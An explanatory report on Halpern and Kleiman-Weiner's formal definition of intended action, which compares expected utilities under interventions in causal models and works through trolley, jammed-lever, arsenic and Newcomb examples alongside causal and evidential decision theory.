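# Defining an intended action by comparing expected utilities in a causal model

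## Deliberate acts, accidents and the causal models used to tell them apart

An intended action is something an agent does on purpose, rather than something that merely happens through the agent's body. Suppose a woman raises her arm to stop a bus. Later, while she is asleep, someone tickles her and her arm goes up again. The two movements may look alike, but she raised her arm only the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Action* presents this puzzle through Ludwig Wittgenstein's classic question of what remains of raising one's arm after one takes away the arm's going up.

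An old and still common way to tell deliberate acts from accidents is to look for a cause inside the agent. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume held, in different ways, that desires or acts of will produce our actions, and modern philosophers often give intentions that role. Under a formal definition from 2018, whether an act was intended depends on how it compares with the other acts open to the agent, given what the agent believed and wanted at the time, and not on what produced the movement.

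### Two questions about intention

Someone can intend an act without intending everything that follows from it. The standard example is the trolley problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people who cannot get off the track in time. An agent pulls a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. The agent presumably intended to pull the lever, since his hand did not slip and nobody bumped into him. The usual view is that he did not intend the man's death, because he was trying to save the five and would have pulled the lever just as readily if the side track had been empty.

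The two questions need separate definitions, one for intending an act and one for intending a result. This report focuses on the first; the second is longer and requires additional formal concepts. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives both. Joseph Halpern is a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Max Kleiman-Weiner was then in the brain and cognitive sciences department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in New Orleans in February 2018. The distinction between intending an act and intending a result was already familiar in the field. Cohen and Levesque had given each its own operator in a logic of intention in 1990, but their logic could not represent an agent's utilities or what would have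 happened otherwise.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tried to define intention as part of a larger attempt to define moral responsibility. Courts and moral philosophers have always had to judge responsibility, and the two argued that autonomous vehicles and other artificial agents now make it a problem for computer science. In an abstract for the University of Toronto's *Perspectives on Ethics* talks, Halpern wrote that AI agents will need formal definitions if they are to apply such notions. He called his own proposals preliminary steps.

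Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take judgments of moral responsibility to have three components:

- *Causation*: did the act actually bring the outcome about? Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. She caused the shattering, although the bottle would have broken anyway.
- *Degree of blameworthiness*: a number from 0 to 1. It starts from how much more likely the outcome was under the chosen act than under an alternative, and it falls if the alternative would have cost the agent dearly. We do not much blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself.
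- *Intention*, of the act and of the outcome.

An agent can be blameworthy for an outcome without intending it, and vice versa. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent who diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death, because it was certain if he pulled the lever and impossible if he did not, yet he did not intend it. In the opposite case, Jones poisons Smith, but Black is waiting to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. If Black would certainly succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he intends to kill Smith. "Fully blameworthy" sounds harsh for the trolley agent, who saved four lives on balance, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner grant that others might prefer the word "responsible". They also decline to merge blameworthiness and intention into a single score, because it is unclear how to combine them.

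They propose that an agent intended an act if he performed it, could have done something else, and expected none of the available acts to turn out better. This definition has not become a settled standard. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem. It recalls that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to find such a definition "the road to hell" in a well-known book on multi-agent systems.

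### The trolley case as a causal model

To work out what an agent could have expected from acts he did not perform, one needs a description of the situation that can be used to reason about events that never took place. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a causal model, which consists of a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The idea of writing causal relations as equations goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the version that Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, used to define what it is for one particular event to cause another.

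Three variables are enough for the basic trolley case.

- A is the *action variable*. It has the value 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. The set of its possible values, written R(A), contains the feasible actions, here just 0 and 1.
- O₁ is 1 if the five people on the main track die and 0 if they live.
- O₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies and 0 if he lives.

The outcome variables have one equation each:

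O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

If the agent pulls the lever, A is 1, O₁ is 0 and O₂ is 1, so the five live and the one man dies. If he doesn't, A is 0, O₁ is 1 and O₂ is 0, so the five die and the man lives. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language, which computes the variable on the left from the expression on the right. O₂ = A and A = O₂ are equivalent in algebra, but in a causal model the second would falsely claim that the man's death causes the agent to pull the lever. Each equation also represents a separate mechanism, so one can change it without changing the others.

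Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give A an equation, A = U, where U is an *exogenous* variable that determines which action the agent takes. The model takes the values of exogenous variables as given, while its equations determine the values of the *endogenous* variables A, O₁ and O₂. The model represents whatever led the agent to the lever, whether deliberation, panic or a stumble, only by the value of U.

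A *context* is a choice of values for all the exogenous variables. The trolley model's only exogenous variable is U, so it has two contexts, U = 0 and U = 1. A causal model together with a context is a *causal setting*, which determines the value of every variable. When U = 1, the three equations require A to be 1, and therefore O₁ to be 0 and O₂ to be 1.

This works because the model is *acyclic*, meaning that its endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Here A comes first and the two outcomes follow. Suppose instead that the agent pulled the lever exactly when the five were going to die, and a modeller wrote this as A = O₁ while keeping O₁ = 1 − A. Then A would have to equal 1 − A, which is impossible if A is 0 or 1, so the equations would have no solution. Other models with loops may have several solutions. Halpern and Pearl think little is lost by excluding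 such models, because a modeller can always attach times to events. The danger to the five at noon can then affect the lever, and the lever can affect whether they are alive a minute later.

An *intervention* shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It replaces the equation of a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation alone. In the context U = 0, the agent stands by and the five die. The intervention A ← 1 replaces A = U with A = 1. The equations for O₁ and O₂ still hold and now give 0 and 1, so if the agent had pulled the lever, the five would have lived and the one man would have died.

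One can intervene on an outcome in the same way. Suppose we set O₂ to 0 in the context U = 1, where the agent does pull the lever, as if someone had snatched the man off the side track. The lever stays pulled and the five stay alive, because neither A nor O₁ depends on O₂. An intervention on a variable can change the variables that depend on it, but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. If the flame is turned down by outside means, the meat comes out rarer, but the gas supply doesn't change.

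A *world* is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, so in the trolley model it consists of three numbers. The table gives the resulting world for each case so far.

| Context | Intervention | A | O₁ | O₂ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | lever untouched, five die |
| U = 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | lever pulled, one dies |
| U = 0 | A ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lever pulled, one dies |
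| U = 1 | O₂ ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | lever pulled, nobody dies |

Three variables with two values each allow eight worlds, but the agent can reach only two of them by his own choice. The world in which nobody dies can be reached only if something interferes with the equation for O₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "world" differently, for an acyclic model plus a context, which Halpern calls a causal setting.

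A modeller could choose different variables for the same story, for example by adding the speed of the trolley or separating the collision on the side track from the death it causes, and in some cases this will change the verdict about what the agent intended. Halpern and Pearl defend this kind of dependence on the model in their theory of causation. In their view, it rightly turns a disagreement about the verdict into one about which model represents the situation better, which is something people argue about in court. The defence has some force, but the dependence also means that nobody can check a formal verdict about intention without seeing the model behind it.

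### What the agent believes and what he wants

The equations so far describe how things are, but an agent acts on what he believes, and he may be unsure of both the equations and the context. Suppose the agent at the lever suspects that it has rusted through. He then has two models in mind. In one, the lever works and the equations above hold. In the other, the lever does nothing, so the five die and the one man lives whatever the agent does. If he thinks the lever very probably works, he might assign probability 0.9 to the causal settings with a working lever and 0.1 to those with a broken one. He may also be unsure of the context, for example if he can't see whether anyone is on the side track. A modeller can then add an exogenous variable for the man's presence, and the agent divides his probability among its values.

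Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the agent's beliefs by the set of causal settings he considers possible and the probability of each before he acts. To judge blame, they would often use the probabilities he ought to have had. A driver who has had several bottles of beer may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may not have read the warning about a drug, but neither is much of an excuse. To judge intention, it is natural to use the agent's own probabilities, because the question is what he was aiming at, however foolish his grounds.

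A utility function represents the agent's wants. It assigns every world w a number, util(w), which is higher the more he likes that world. Someone who cares only about how many people die, and counts every death the same, might assign −5 to the world with five deaths and −1 to the world with one. The function applies to whole worlds rather than single variables, and a world includes the value of A, so the agent can also care about the act itself. He may dislike the effort of pulling or being the one who pulled. His wants need not be selfish, since he may prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners.

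An agent's *epistemic state* consists of the causal settings he considers possible, their probabilities and his utility function. Here the term covers desires as well as the knowledge or belief it usually suggests.

From an epistemic state one can calculate the *expected utility* of an act. This is an average of the utilities of the act's possible results, in which each result counts in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, introduces it with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0 for her, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with her hands free has 10. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 in any weather, so the expected utility of taking it is 5. For leaving it at home the sum is

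0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Taking the umbrella comes out ahead, even though only the walker who leaves it behind has a chance of the result she likes best.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose getting wet has utility 2 instead of 0, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free 8. She still ranks the three results as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the comparison is reversed. A definition that compares expected utilities therefore needs more information than a ranking of worlds. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility.

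Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses to maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, that working these out takes real effort, and that it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right rule for making decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory also wrongly predicts people's choices in many real situations.

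With the assumption in place, we can calculate expected utility for the lever as we did for the umbrella. For each causal setting that the agent considers possible, we set A to 1 by intervention and solve the equations to get a world, which has a utility. We multiply that utility by the probability of the setting. The sum of these products over all the settings is the expected utility of pulling the lever, and the same steps with A set to 0 give the expected utility of leaving it alone.

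## The definition and a worked calculation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base the action test on comparing expected utilities in this way. They also require that the agent performed the act and had an alternative.

### Definition 4.1

Write the agent's epistemic state as (Pr, K, util), where K is the set of causal settings he considers possible and Pr gives their probabilities. Write (M₀, u₀) for the actual setting, the one in which he really acted. Action a was intended in (M₀, u₀), given this epistemic state, if three conditions hold:

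- *Performance condition*: (M₀, u₀) ⊨ A = a.
- *Choice condition*: |R(A)| ≥ 2.
- *Comparison condition*: for every action a′ in R(A),

Σ Pr(M, u) × [util(w(M, A ← a, u)) − util(w(M, A ← a′, u))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the settings (M, u) in K.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the setting on its left. |R(A)| is the number of feasible actions, and w(M, A ← a, u) is the world we get by setting A to a by intervention in model M and context u, then solving the equations.

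The subscripts on M₀ and u₀ are additions to the original notation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the same letters for the setting in which the agent acted and for the settings in the sum, and they also use a bold u for utility. Reusing the letters is mathematically valid, because the summation sign gives them a new meaning inside the formula. But readers can easily think the formula is about what really happened, when the sum covers only what the agent thought might happen. The actual setting may not even belong to K, because the agent may never have considered it.

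The performance condition takes the actual setting and the act as its input. To check it, we solve the equations without any intervention and see whether A has the value a. This excludes acts that the agent considered but dropped and acts that somebody prevented. The condition does not depend on anything in the agent's mind, so both the sleeping woman whose arm goes up and the woman at the bus stop satisfy it. However, it depends on how the modeller describes the act. Suppose a man sets out to cross a road and a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. He performed the act if the value of A is "steps off the kerb", but not if it is "crosses the road".

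The choice condition depends only on the list of feasible actions. The condition excludes any act that the model treats as the only thing the agent could have done, such as an epileptic's seizure. The comparison condition would always hold for such an act, because the act would be compared only with itself and the sum would be 0.

The comparison condition depends on the agent's whole epistemic state and the list of feasible actions. The formula sums the differences in utility across settings, which is equivalent to subtracting one act's expected utility from the other's. The condition therefore holds when the expected utility of a is at least as high as that of every feasible alternative, and fails if even one alternative has a higher expected utility.

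### Pulling a lever that may be jammed

Suppose the agent at the trolley lever thinks that it works with probability 0.8 and is jammed with probability 0.2. If it works, the equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A, as before. If it is jammed, they are O₁ = 1 and O₂ = 0. "Pulling" here means heaving on the handle, which he can do in either case. Each death costs him 1 unit of utility and the effort of pulling costs him 0.1, so

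util(w) = −5 × O₁ − O₂ − 0.1 × A.

Each of the two models also has the contexts U = 0 and U = 1. An intervention on A overrides U, so both contexts lead to the same world and we can add their probabilities. That leaves four cases.

| Lever | Probability | Act | O₁ | O₂ | util(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | 0.8 | pull | 0 | 1 | −1.1 |
| jammed | 0.2 | pull | 1 | 0 | −5.1 |
| works | 0.8 | stand by | 1 | 0 | −5 |
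| jammed | 0.2 | stand by | 1 | 0 | −5 |

The expected utility of pulling is

0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × (−5.1) = −0.88 − 1.02 = −1.9.

The expected utility of standing by is −5, because the five die either way.

Suppose the agent pulls the lever. He performed the act, he had two feasible actions, and −1.9 is greater than −5. All three conditions hold, so he intended to pull.

We get the same result by adding up the differences, as the formula does. If the lever works, pulling is 3.9 better than standing by. If it is jammed, pulling is 0.1 worse, since he makes the effort for nothing. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 3.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.1, which is the gap between −1.9 and −5. An intended act can therefore be worse than the alternative in some of the settings the agent considers possible.

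An intended action can also be the wrong one in the actual setting. If the lever was jammed, the agent pulled it to no effect and the five died. He still intended to pull, because the definition uses the actual setting only to determine whether he pulled. Finding out a minute later that the lever was jammed doesn't change this, since Pr contains his probabilities from before the act.

If he gives the lever a probability p of working, the expected utility of pulling it is −5.1 + 4p. This is at least −5, the expected utility of not pulling it, when p is at least 0.025. A one-in-forty chance is enough because he values saving a net four lives far more than avoiding the effort.

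### An agent who does not pull

A second man with the same beliefs and utilities stands by while the trolley kills the five. He performed the act of standing by and could have done something else. But standing by has an expected utility of −5 and pulling has −1.9, so the comparison condition fails and he did not intend to stand by.

This is the right answer for some bystanders, who may have frozen or reached for the lever and missed. But many others would say they could not bring themselves to kill a man. They stood by on purpose, so it would be wrong to treat their inaction like a failed attempt to pull the lever. The mistake comes from the utility function, which counts deaths and effort but omits their reluctance to kill.

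To put it in, we can subtract 10 units from any world in which the agent pulls the lever and the man on the side track dies:

util(w) = −5 × O₁ − O₂ − 0.1 × A − 10 × A × O₂.

In this model the man can die only if the agent diverts the trolley, so the new term applies exactly when the agent has caused his death. If the man could also die of a heart attack, the model would need another variable to distinguish the two causes of death.

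Only one of the four cases changes. Pulling a working lever now has a utility of −11.1 instead of −1.1, and the expected utility of pulling becomes

0.8 × (−11.1) + 0.2 × (−5.1) = −8.88 − 1.02 = −9.9.

Standing by still has −5, so both verdicts reverse.

| What the agent does | Cares about deaths and effort | Also cares about causing a death |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls | intended (−1.9 against −5) | not intended (−9.9 against −5) |
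| Stands by | not intended (−5 against −1.9) | intended (−5 against −9.9) |

The verdicts reverse once the extra term exceeds 3.875. The man who cannot bring himself to kill then intends to stand by. If he stumbles against the lever and diverts the trolley, he did not intend to pull it. The comparison condition is meant to identify this kind of accident.

The utility function must therefore include everything that motivates the agent, including squeamishness, loyalty and laziness. It should exclude anything that doesn't motivate him, even if it ought to. A philosopher's view that causing one death is no worse than letting one happen has no bearing on what this man intended.

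Decision theorists have a similar requirement for the outcomes they assign utilities to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. How good lemonade is depends on the weather, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome, and "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is better. If company matters too, the outcome must also include who shares the drink. A causal model therefore needs a variable for every feature that the agent cares about and that could differ between his options.

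Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness treats the cost of an act separately, including costs such as mental effort, time and emotional strain. The action test has no separate term for costs, so they count only if util includes them.

This freedom can be abused, because someone who has seen what an agent did can always add a term that rewards the agent for having done it. Any act will then pass the comparison condition, which makes the test uninformative. The evidence for the utilities therefore has to come at least partly from something other than the act itself, such as what the agent said or how he behaved on other occasions.

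### No degrees of intention

Under the action test, an act is either intended or not, whereas blameworthiness comes in degrees. An agent whose act was better than the alternative by 3.1 units did not intend it any more than an agent whose act was better by 0.01.

The margin depends on the scale of the utilities, so we would have to fix that scale before using the margin as a degree of intention. If we multiply every utility in the lever case by 10, the margin grows from 3.1 to 31, even though the agent's beliefs and preferences haven't changed. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) does define a degree of intention, but for outcomes rather than acts. Its "intention quotient" can measure how committed an agent is to reaching a certain state.

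A sharp boundary can produce odd results close to it. An agent who counts only deaths and effort and gives the lever a 3% chance of working expects −4.98 from pulling, and so he intends to pull. With a 2% chance he expects −5.02, which is worse than not pulling. If he pulls anyway, then by this definition he did not intend to, even if he walked up to the lever and took hold of it with both hands. Whether the test can classify deliberate acts as unintended because they fall short of the best option is a serious question, and a later section returns to it.

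### Why plans fall outside the test

The performance condition also makes the test retrospective. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that we do not call an act intended or unintended unless someone has performed it. The definition in their longer version reflects this by using "was intended", though the version in the conference proceedings uses "is intended".

Strictly, the definition gives only the conditions for an act to count as intended, and both a stumble and an act that never took place fail them. A remark in the paper distinguishes the two cases. If the agent performed the act but another condition fails, the act was unintended. If he did not perform it, there is no verdict, so the man who stands by neither intended to pull the lever nor pulled it unintentionally.

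The action test therefore does not apply to a plan for tomorrow, though such plans are a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The action test concerns only the third. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second, which is closer to the question of which outcomes someone intended, and sets the other two aside.

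The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 account had the same gap. He explained acting intentionally in terms of the agent's reasons for acting. He later accepted that this left out intentions for the future, because a person can intend to do something without having taken any step towards it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet.

We can use the comparison condition on its own to calculate whether writing the review tomorrow has the highest expected utility, given the reviewer's present beliefs and utilities. But he may have most reason to write it, given those beliefs and utilities, and still not have made up his mind. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, stresses that an intention involves a commitment, which a strong preference lacks. Cohen and Levesque's logic of intention deals with plans over time, and Halpern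 and Kleiman-Weiner think it is so complicated partly because it has to ensure that the agent stays committed to his plan.

A modeller could also treat making the plan as the act. The variable A would then have the values "decides to write the review" and "does not decide", and the test would apply once the reviewer has decided. It would show whether he made the decision intentionally, not whether he intends to write the review.

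Some philosophers would object to drawing a line here. On a view inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing so, even if he has not yet done anything observable. The action test cannot represent being on the way to an action, because A either has the value "visits the zoo" or does not.

The restriction does little harm when we judge what someone has done, since there is an act to judge. It matters more for an agent deciding what to do next. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect an autonomous agent that applies their definitions to rely mostly on the forward-looking ones, especially blameworthiness. Their definition of intending an outcome is also forward-looking.

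### The cost of computing the verdict

Once the epistemic state is given, the test needs little computation. We compute one world for each combination of a setting in K and a feasible action, and each world takes only one pass through the variables because the model is acyclic. The lever case required four worlds. With 1,000 settings and 50 actions there would be 50,000, which a computer can still handle easily.

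This method is *polynomial*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which here includes the number of settings and the number of actions. However, the number of settings can be very large. If an agent is unsure about 30 separate yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible settings. So although the test is fast relative to the number of settings, there may be too many of them to list.

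Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect intended outcomes to be much harder to compute. Their definition for outcomes requires finding a set of outcome variables that accounts for the agent's choice and contains no smaller set that also accounts for it. With 20 outcome variables, there are over a million sets to consider.

They conjecture that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above the better-known class NP. For a problem in NP, one can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence, just as one can quickly check a completed sudoku that took a long time to solve. For the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, even the check may be slow, because one has to show that something exists for which all of a huge number of possible objections fail. In the case of outcomes, the objections are the smaller sets.

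The conjecture is based on the problem of deciding whether an act is part of a cause of an outcome, which has a similar logical form and is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. But such results can depend on the details of a definition. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) shows that under a slightly changed definition of causation, deciding whether a single event is a cause drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete.

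The difficulty may be smaller in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that few outcomes usually affect an agent's utility. If the set has at most k variables for some fixed k, the problem becomes polynomial again, with k as the exponent. For 20 variables and sets of at most three, there are 1,350 sets to check instead of about a million. But Ward and colleagues, who apply a behavioural version of their own revised definition of intended outcomes to a trained game-playing system, say that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice.

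## What the causal setting contributes

The action test uses the actual setting only to check what the agent did. It determines the results of each option in the settings he considers possible, so he can be badly wrong about the world and still intend what he does.

### Sugar that turns out to be arsenic

Ruth makes tea for a guest and stirs in a spoonful of white powder from an unlabelled jar. She thinks the powder is sugar, but it is arsenic, and the guest dies.

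Let A be 1 if Ruth adds the powder and 0 if she does not. The exogenous variable P is 1 if the jar holds arsenic and 0 if it holds sugar. A second exogenous variable, U, determines what Ruth does, so A = U. The outcome S is 1 if the guest drinks sweet tea, and the outcome D is 1 if the guest dies.

S = A × (1 − P)

D = A × P

Ruth likes her guests to enjoy their tea and would be horrified to kill one, so let util(w) = S − 1,000 × D.

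In the actual setting, U and P are both 1. The performance condition requires only that Ruth add the powder, which she does, so it would also hold if the jar contained sugar. She never considered that the powder might be arsenic, so P is 0 in every setting in K. In those settings, adding the powder has a utility of 1 and leaving it out has a utility of 0. Ruth had two feasible actions and chose the one that was better given her beliefs, so she intended to add the powder. The calculation does not use the actual outcome's utility of −1,000.

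She need not be certain about the jar. If she gives arsenic a probability p, the expected utility of adding the powder is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001p,

which is positive as long as p is below roughly one in a thousand. Now take a poisoner who hates the guest, believes the jar holds arsenic and is wrong, because it holds sugar. He also intended to add the powder, although all he achieved was a pleasant cup of tea.

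Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, separate the true model from the believed one in the same way. In one example, a British Governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the Governor's model, the bounty leads people to hunt and the snake population falls from 1 to 0, so only the cost of the bounty remains and his utility is −1. Without a bounty, the population stays at 1 and his utility is −2. In the true model, people also breed cobras for the reward and many escape, so the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5.

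Halpern and colleagues study how such agents revise their beliefs rather than what they intend, but the action test applies directly. The Governor compared −1 with −2, so he intended to offer the bounty. The true model was not in K, because he had not considered that people might breed snakes. He will withdraw the bounty once he sees the snakes, but that is a new act, based on a new epistemic state.

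An agent may never discover that a causal belief is wrong. Halpern and colleagues also describe a tribe whose members pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The members expect a utility of 9 if they pray and 0 if they do not. Since they never skip a day, they never see evidence against their belief, and every morning's prayer satisfies the comparison condition.

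### Performing an act and hearing that one has performed it

The comparison condition evaluates every act using the probabilities that the agent gave the settings in K before acting. Using the same probabilities for every act is a substantive choice, because an act can also be evidence about the setting.

Suppose a woman with a cough is wondering whether to see a doctor. She knows that people like her mostly go when they are seriously ill, because illness affects their mood in ways they don't notice. Before deciding, she gives these probabilities to the four possibilities:

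| Her health | What she does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| seriously ill | goes to the doctor | 5/30 |
| not seriously ill | goes to the doctor | 5/30 |
| seriously ill | stays at home | 1/30 |
| not seriously ill | stays at home | 19/30 |

An untreated serious illness has a utility of −100 for her and a treated one −40. The visit itself costs 1.

An intervention on her act does not change her health, so she gives illness a probability of 6/30, or 0.2, whichever act she is considering. The expected utility of going is

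0.2 × (−41) + 0.8 × (−1) = −9,

and that of staying at home is 0.2 × (−100) = −20. If she goes, she intended to.

To evaluate going by *conditioning*, one instead discards the settings in which she stays at home and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Serious illness then has a probability of 1/2, and going has an expected utility of −21. Among the settings in which she stays at home, serious illness has a probability of only 1/20, so staying has an expected utility of −5. Staying at home therefore comes out better, even though it would only be evidence of good health and not a cause of it.

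Conditioning replaces Pr(M, u) with Pr(M, u | A = a), so the weights change with the act. *Evidential decision theory*, which philosophers associate with Richard Jeffrey, ranks acts by conditional expectations of this kind. Its defenders answer objections based on medical cases by arguing that a patient who pays attention to how she feels already has the evidence before she decides, so her decision tells her nothing more about her health. This may well be true of many real patients, but the patient in the example is unaware of what influences her decision, so the argument does not apply to her.

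### A test built on causal decision theory

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula uses intervention instead of conditioning, which clearly places it within *causal decision theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this theory makes the probabilities of outcomes depend on an option causally rather than merely evidentially. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not argue for this choice or discuss the rival theory, evidential decision theory.

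Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person facing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. They weight the value of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would come about if he did. One can rewrite the sum in the action test in this form. For a given act a, group the settings in K by the world to which the intervention A ← a leads, and add up the probabilities in each group. The expected utility of a is then

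Σ Pr(w would result from a) × util(w),

where the sum runs over worlds. This is Gibbard and Harper's formula with worlds as the outcomes.

David Lewis formulated the theory differently in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He divided the agent's uncertainty among *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on his acts. The weight of each hypothesis stays the same whichever act is being evaluated. A causal setting can serve as such a hypothesis, because its equations and context determine what would follow from each feasible action. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two formulas agree if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have had.

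Lewis rejected that assumption, and Gallow shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would certainly lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, and both have probability 0. The formula then gives the bet an expected value of 0, as if it were harmless. Lewis avoided this by assuming only that there are facts about what the *chances* would have been.

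The action test avoids the problem by making the assumption that Lewis rejected. A context fixes the value of every exogenous variable, including one for how the coin would land if tossed. Each context therefore settles how the coin would land even if nobody tosses it, though the agent may be unsure which context is the actual one.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed putting interventions into a theory of choice in 1994, before Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did so. Hitchcock (2016) extended Meek and Glymour's analysis to situations with crystal balls and time travellers. Wolfgang Schwarz is less convinced that interventions add anything new. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, he raises three problems for the proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to more or less the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms.

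Reuben Stern combines the two approaches in *Interventionist decision theory*, where he treats Lewis's dependency hypotheses as hypotheses about causal models. The action test has the same structure. It never conditions on the act, so unlike a method that conditions on the news of an intervention, it doesn't need to assume that this news carries no information about anything the intervention doesn't affect. The assumption seems reasonable because an intervention has no causes inside the model, but Stern warns in *The Chances of Choices* that it can fail for an agent with "exotic evidence" about something downstream, such as a glimpse of the future.

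### Newcomb's problem

Causal and evidential theories disagree most sharply about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick (1969) made famous in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and you may take only the opaque box or both. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Nozick supposes only that the prediction is almost certainly correct, so for the calculation, let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice you make.

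| | Opaque box is empty | Opaque box is full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose the agent's utility is the number of dollars she receives. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. An intervention on her choice doesn't affect what the predictor did earlier, so q is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 1,000,000q dollars and taking both has 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

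Conditioning gives a very different result. If she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and her expected gain is

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, and her expected gain is

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Suppose she finds the evidential argument convincing, thinks it over for a week and takes only the opaque box. She performed the act and could have done otherwise. But the comparison condition fails by $1,000, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition she did not intend to take one box. This result comes from applying their formula to Newcomb's problem, which they do not discuss.

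Many people would agree with her. Nozick found that people were nearly always sure of the answer but divided almost evenly over what it was. The wiki article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. If the 31.2% cared only about the money and acted on their view, the action test would classify their considered choice as unintended, as it would a slip of the hand.

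The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so leaving the $1,000 behind cannot put a million in the other box. One-boxers reply that people who take one box tend to end up rich and people who take both poor. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, and that this doesn't make it rational to leave money behind once the prediction has been made.

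One might object that the calculation depends on reading "if she took one box" in a particular way. We sometimes reason backwards, and say that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8 a.m. If he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. An intervention excludes such reasoning, because it replaces the equation for A and leaves everything earlier as it was. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the same for their conditionals, as *Two-boxing is irrational* allows. But stipulating how the conditionals work doesn't show that a rational person should choose by them, and one-boxers deny that she should.

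Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case that is harder on the causal side. Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition on it and offers Suzie a choice of two bets. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. The proposition is that the past has caused Suzie to take Bet 2, so she is certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2 and to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1.

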